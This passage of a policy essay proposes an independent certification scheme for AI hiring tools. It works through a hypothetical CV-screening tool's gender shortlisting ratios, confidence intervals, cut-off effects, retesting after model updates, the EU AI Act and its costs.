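The opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still face claims over practices that exclude one group more than another, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers that the opinion doesn't free them to stop monitoring their selection tools. That could change because, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, a case on this kind of liability is heading to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law.

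A scheme that relied on the legal authority of the four-fifths guideline could therefore lose its limit suddenly. The illustrative scheme instead includes 0.80 in its own criteria because the figure is convenient and many employers already know it. The committee would have to defend the figure on those grounds, and could reasonably choose a stricter one.

A ratio also can't show whether a difference is justified. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening tool under US civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. The scheme tests this separately by comparing scores with later job performance.

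### The CV-screening tool

The recruitment software, now at version 4.1, screens a million English-language applications a year for warehouse jobs. It is high-risk under the AI Act and in the high tier of the scheme, so it needs an investigation.

The assessor collects 10,000 applications the company has never seen, half from men and half from women, with the same mix of qualifications and years of experience. The software shortlists 1,500 of the men (30%) and 1,050 of the women (21%). The ratio is 21/30, or 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.75, so bad luck in the sample can't explain the result. The company corrects the software, and the assessor tests version 4.2 on a fresh set of the same size.

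| Criterion | Limit | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's | Whole 95% interval above 0.80 | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75), fail | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), pass |
| Women's share of the training data divided by their share of applicants | At least 0.80 | 0.34, fail | 0.86, pass |
| Correlation between score and later job performance | Whole 95% interval above 0.15 | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.39), pass | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37), pass |
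| Decisions that change when only the file format changes | Below 1% | 0.4%, pass | 0.4%, pass |

A real assessment would also cover age, disability and ethnicity. Assessors in the EU have had trouble with ethnicity because data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity data. An exception for detecting and correcting bias used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. The EU's 2026 amendment extended it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI, who may use such data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The amendment's preamble doesn't mention independent assessors, so an assessor would probably have to work through the provider or an employer.

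### What each level would have caught

A careless document review might have missed the problem in version 4.1, because the company's fairness report had the right heading and a reassuring conclusion. The report covered 100 men and 100 women. The software shortlisted 30 of the men and 21 of the women, and the company accurately reported no statistically significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's runs from 0.43 to 1.14, so the software could be shortlisting women less than half as often as men, or slightly favouring them. A good reviewer would reject the report because the sample is too small, and would question why women made up only 12% of the training data.

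The second level, with its 10,000 applications, reveals the unfair ratio but not its cause. It also shows only how the software behaves at the cut-off score the assessor used.

The assessor investigates and finds the cause in the training data. Managers had often rejected applicants with career breaks, which were more common among women, and the software learned to do the same. The company removes information about career breaks, adds applications from women until they make up 30% of the training data, and retrains the software to produce version 4.2.

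The investigation also shows that customers use very different cut-offs, which neither of the other levels would have revealed. The table gives approximate results for version 4.1, assuming that men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.59 |

The software is identical in all three rows. A provider free to set the cut-off for its own test would choose 60% and get a ratio just above four-fifths, while its most selective customers were shortlisting women at little more than half the rate of men. An employer therefore learns very little from a fairness result that doesn't state the cut-off.

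The certificate for version 4.2 covers warehouse jobs, applications in English, and settings that shortlist at least a quarter of applicants. An employer that shortlists only one in ten isn't covered. On the same assumption, its ratio would be about 0.86, but because so few applicants are shortlisted, the assessor would need more than 15,000 men and 15,000 women to show that the ratio was above 0.80. The employer could pay for that test or use a looser setting.

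### After a model update

Three months later, the developer of the underlying model releases a new version, and the company uses it to build version 4.3. The assessor runs versions 4.2 and 4.3 on the same 10,000 applications and finds that their shortlisting decisions differ on 640, or 6.4%. This exceeds the 1% limit, so version 4.3 needs a full test.

On fresh applications, version 4.3 shortlists 1,450 of 5,000 men and 1,218 of 5,000 women. The ratio is 0.84, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.90, so the software narrowly fails. This is harsh on a product that is probably good enough. But if the scheme used only the ratio, a provider could benefit from running a small test, where chance has a larger effect.

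The company may ask for one larger test. The assessor then uses a 99% interval, because a second attempt raises the chance of passing by luck. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women and the same selection rates as in the first test, the interval would run from 0.805 to 0.877, and version 4.3 would pass.

Until then, version 4.2 keeps its certificate. Customers who stay on it remain covered, but those whose software updated automatically lose coverage. If the model's developer switches off the old model before version 4.3 passes, the company has no certified product to sell, and the register shows that. Separately, the company must decide for itself whether the update counts as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

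### The legal limits

A certificate from this scheme would give no presumption of conformity, because the scheme's criteria are not a harmonised standard. An authority could investigate version 4.2 and decide that a ratio of 0.90 wasn't good enough.

The certificate also cannot replace the CE marking. Once the high-risk duties begin, the company must still complete internal control, and a provider that needs a notified body must still use one. Article 48 applies the EU's general rules on CE marking, which prohibit other marks that could mislead people about what the CE marking means, so the scheme's logo should look nothing like it. If the committee put a use in the medium tier but the Act classed it as high-risk, the Act's high-risk duties would apply in full.

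The company could include the assessor's results in the technical documentation that the Act requires. The results would be good evidence, but an authority wouldn't have to accept them.

American law offers little more. Dhiman reports that in 2026 Colorado repealed and replaced its AI law, which had given a defence to companies that followed recognised frameworks. A company certified under a new private scheme would have an even weaker claim to such a defence.

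### Is it worth paying for?

The obvious objection is that the scheme adds cost without any legal benefit. At the Commission's 2021 assumed rate of €1,000 a day, a 60-day investigation would cost €60,000, at least eight times the Commission's estimate for verifying an average high-risk system.

The €60,000 investigation costs six cents per application for a product that handles a million applications a year. Women send 350,000 of those applications. If real applicants resemble those in the test, the nine-point gap in version 4.1 kept about 31,500 women a year off shortlists they would have made at the men's rate. Version 4.2 passed, but it would still keep about 9,800 off. The investigation costs less than €3 for each woman who no longer misses a shortlist in the first year, excluding the cost of correcting the software.

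The women don't pay for the assessment, though, and the company gains from it only if its customers care. Employers have some reason to care, because they can face discrimination claims over the tools they use. But some will prefer not to know, because a careful test also creates a record that the old version had a ratio of 0.70, which a rejected applicant's lawyer could use. In the United States, the Justice Department's opinion has also left employers unsure whether they should keep testing for unintentional bias at all.

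The AI Act will require the company to test its software and examine its data anyway, and it can reuse the results. The extra cost covers an outsider's time and a test that the company couldn't design to suit itself. Large employers and public bodies could make that worthwhile by asking for the public report in their tenders.

The objection is mostly right for small providers. A start-up that screens 20,000 applications a year would pay €3 per application, which may be more than it charges. It would do better to buy a single test and show customers the results without a certificate, or to ask its largest customer to share the cost of an investigation. The maker of a spam filter can usually skip the scheme, because its customers can try the product for a week and see which emails it misfiles.
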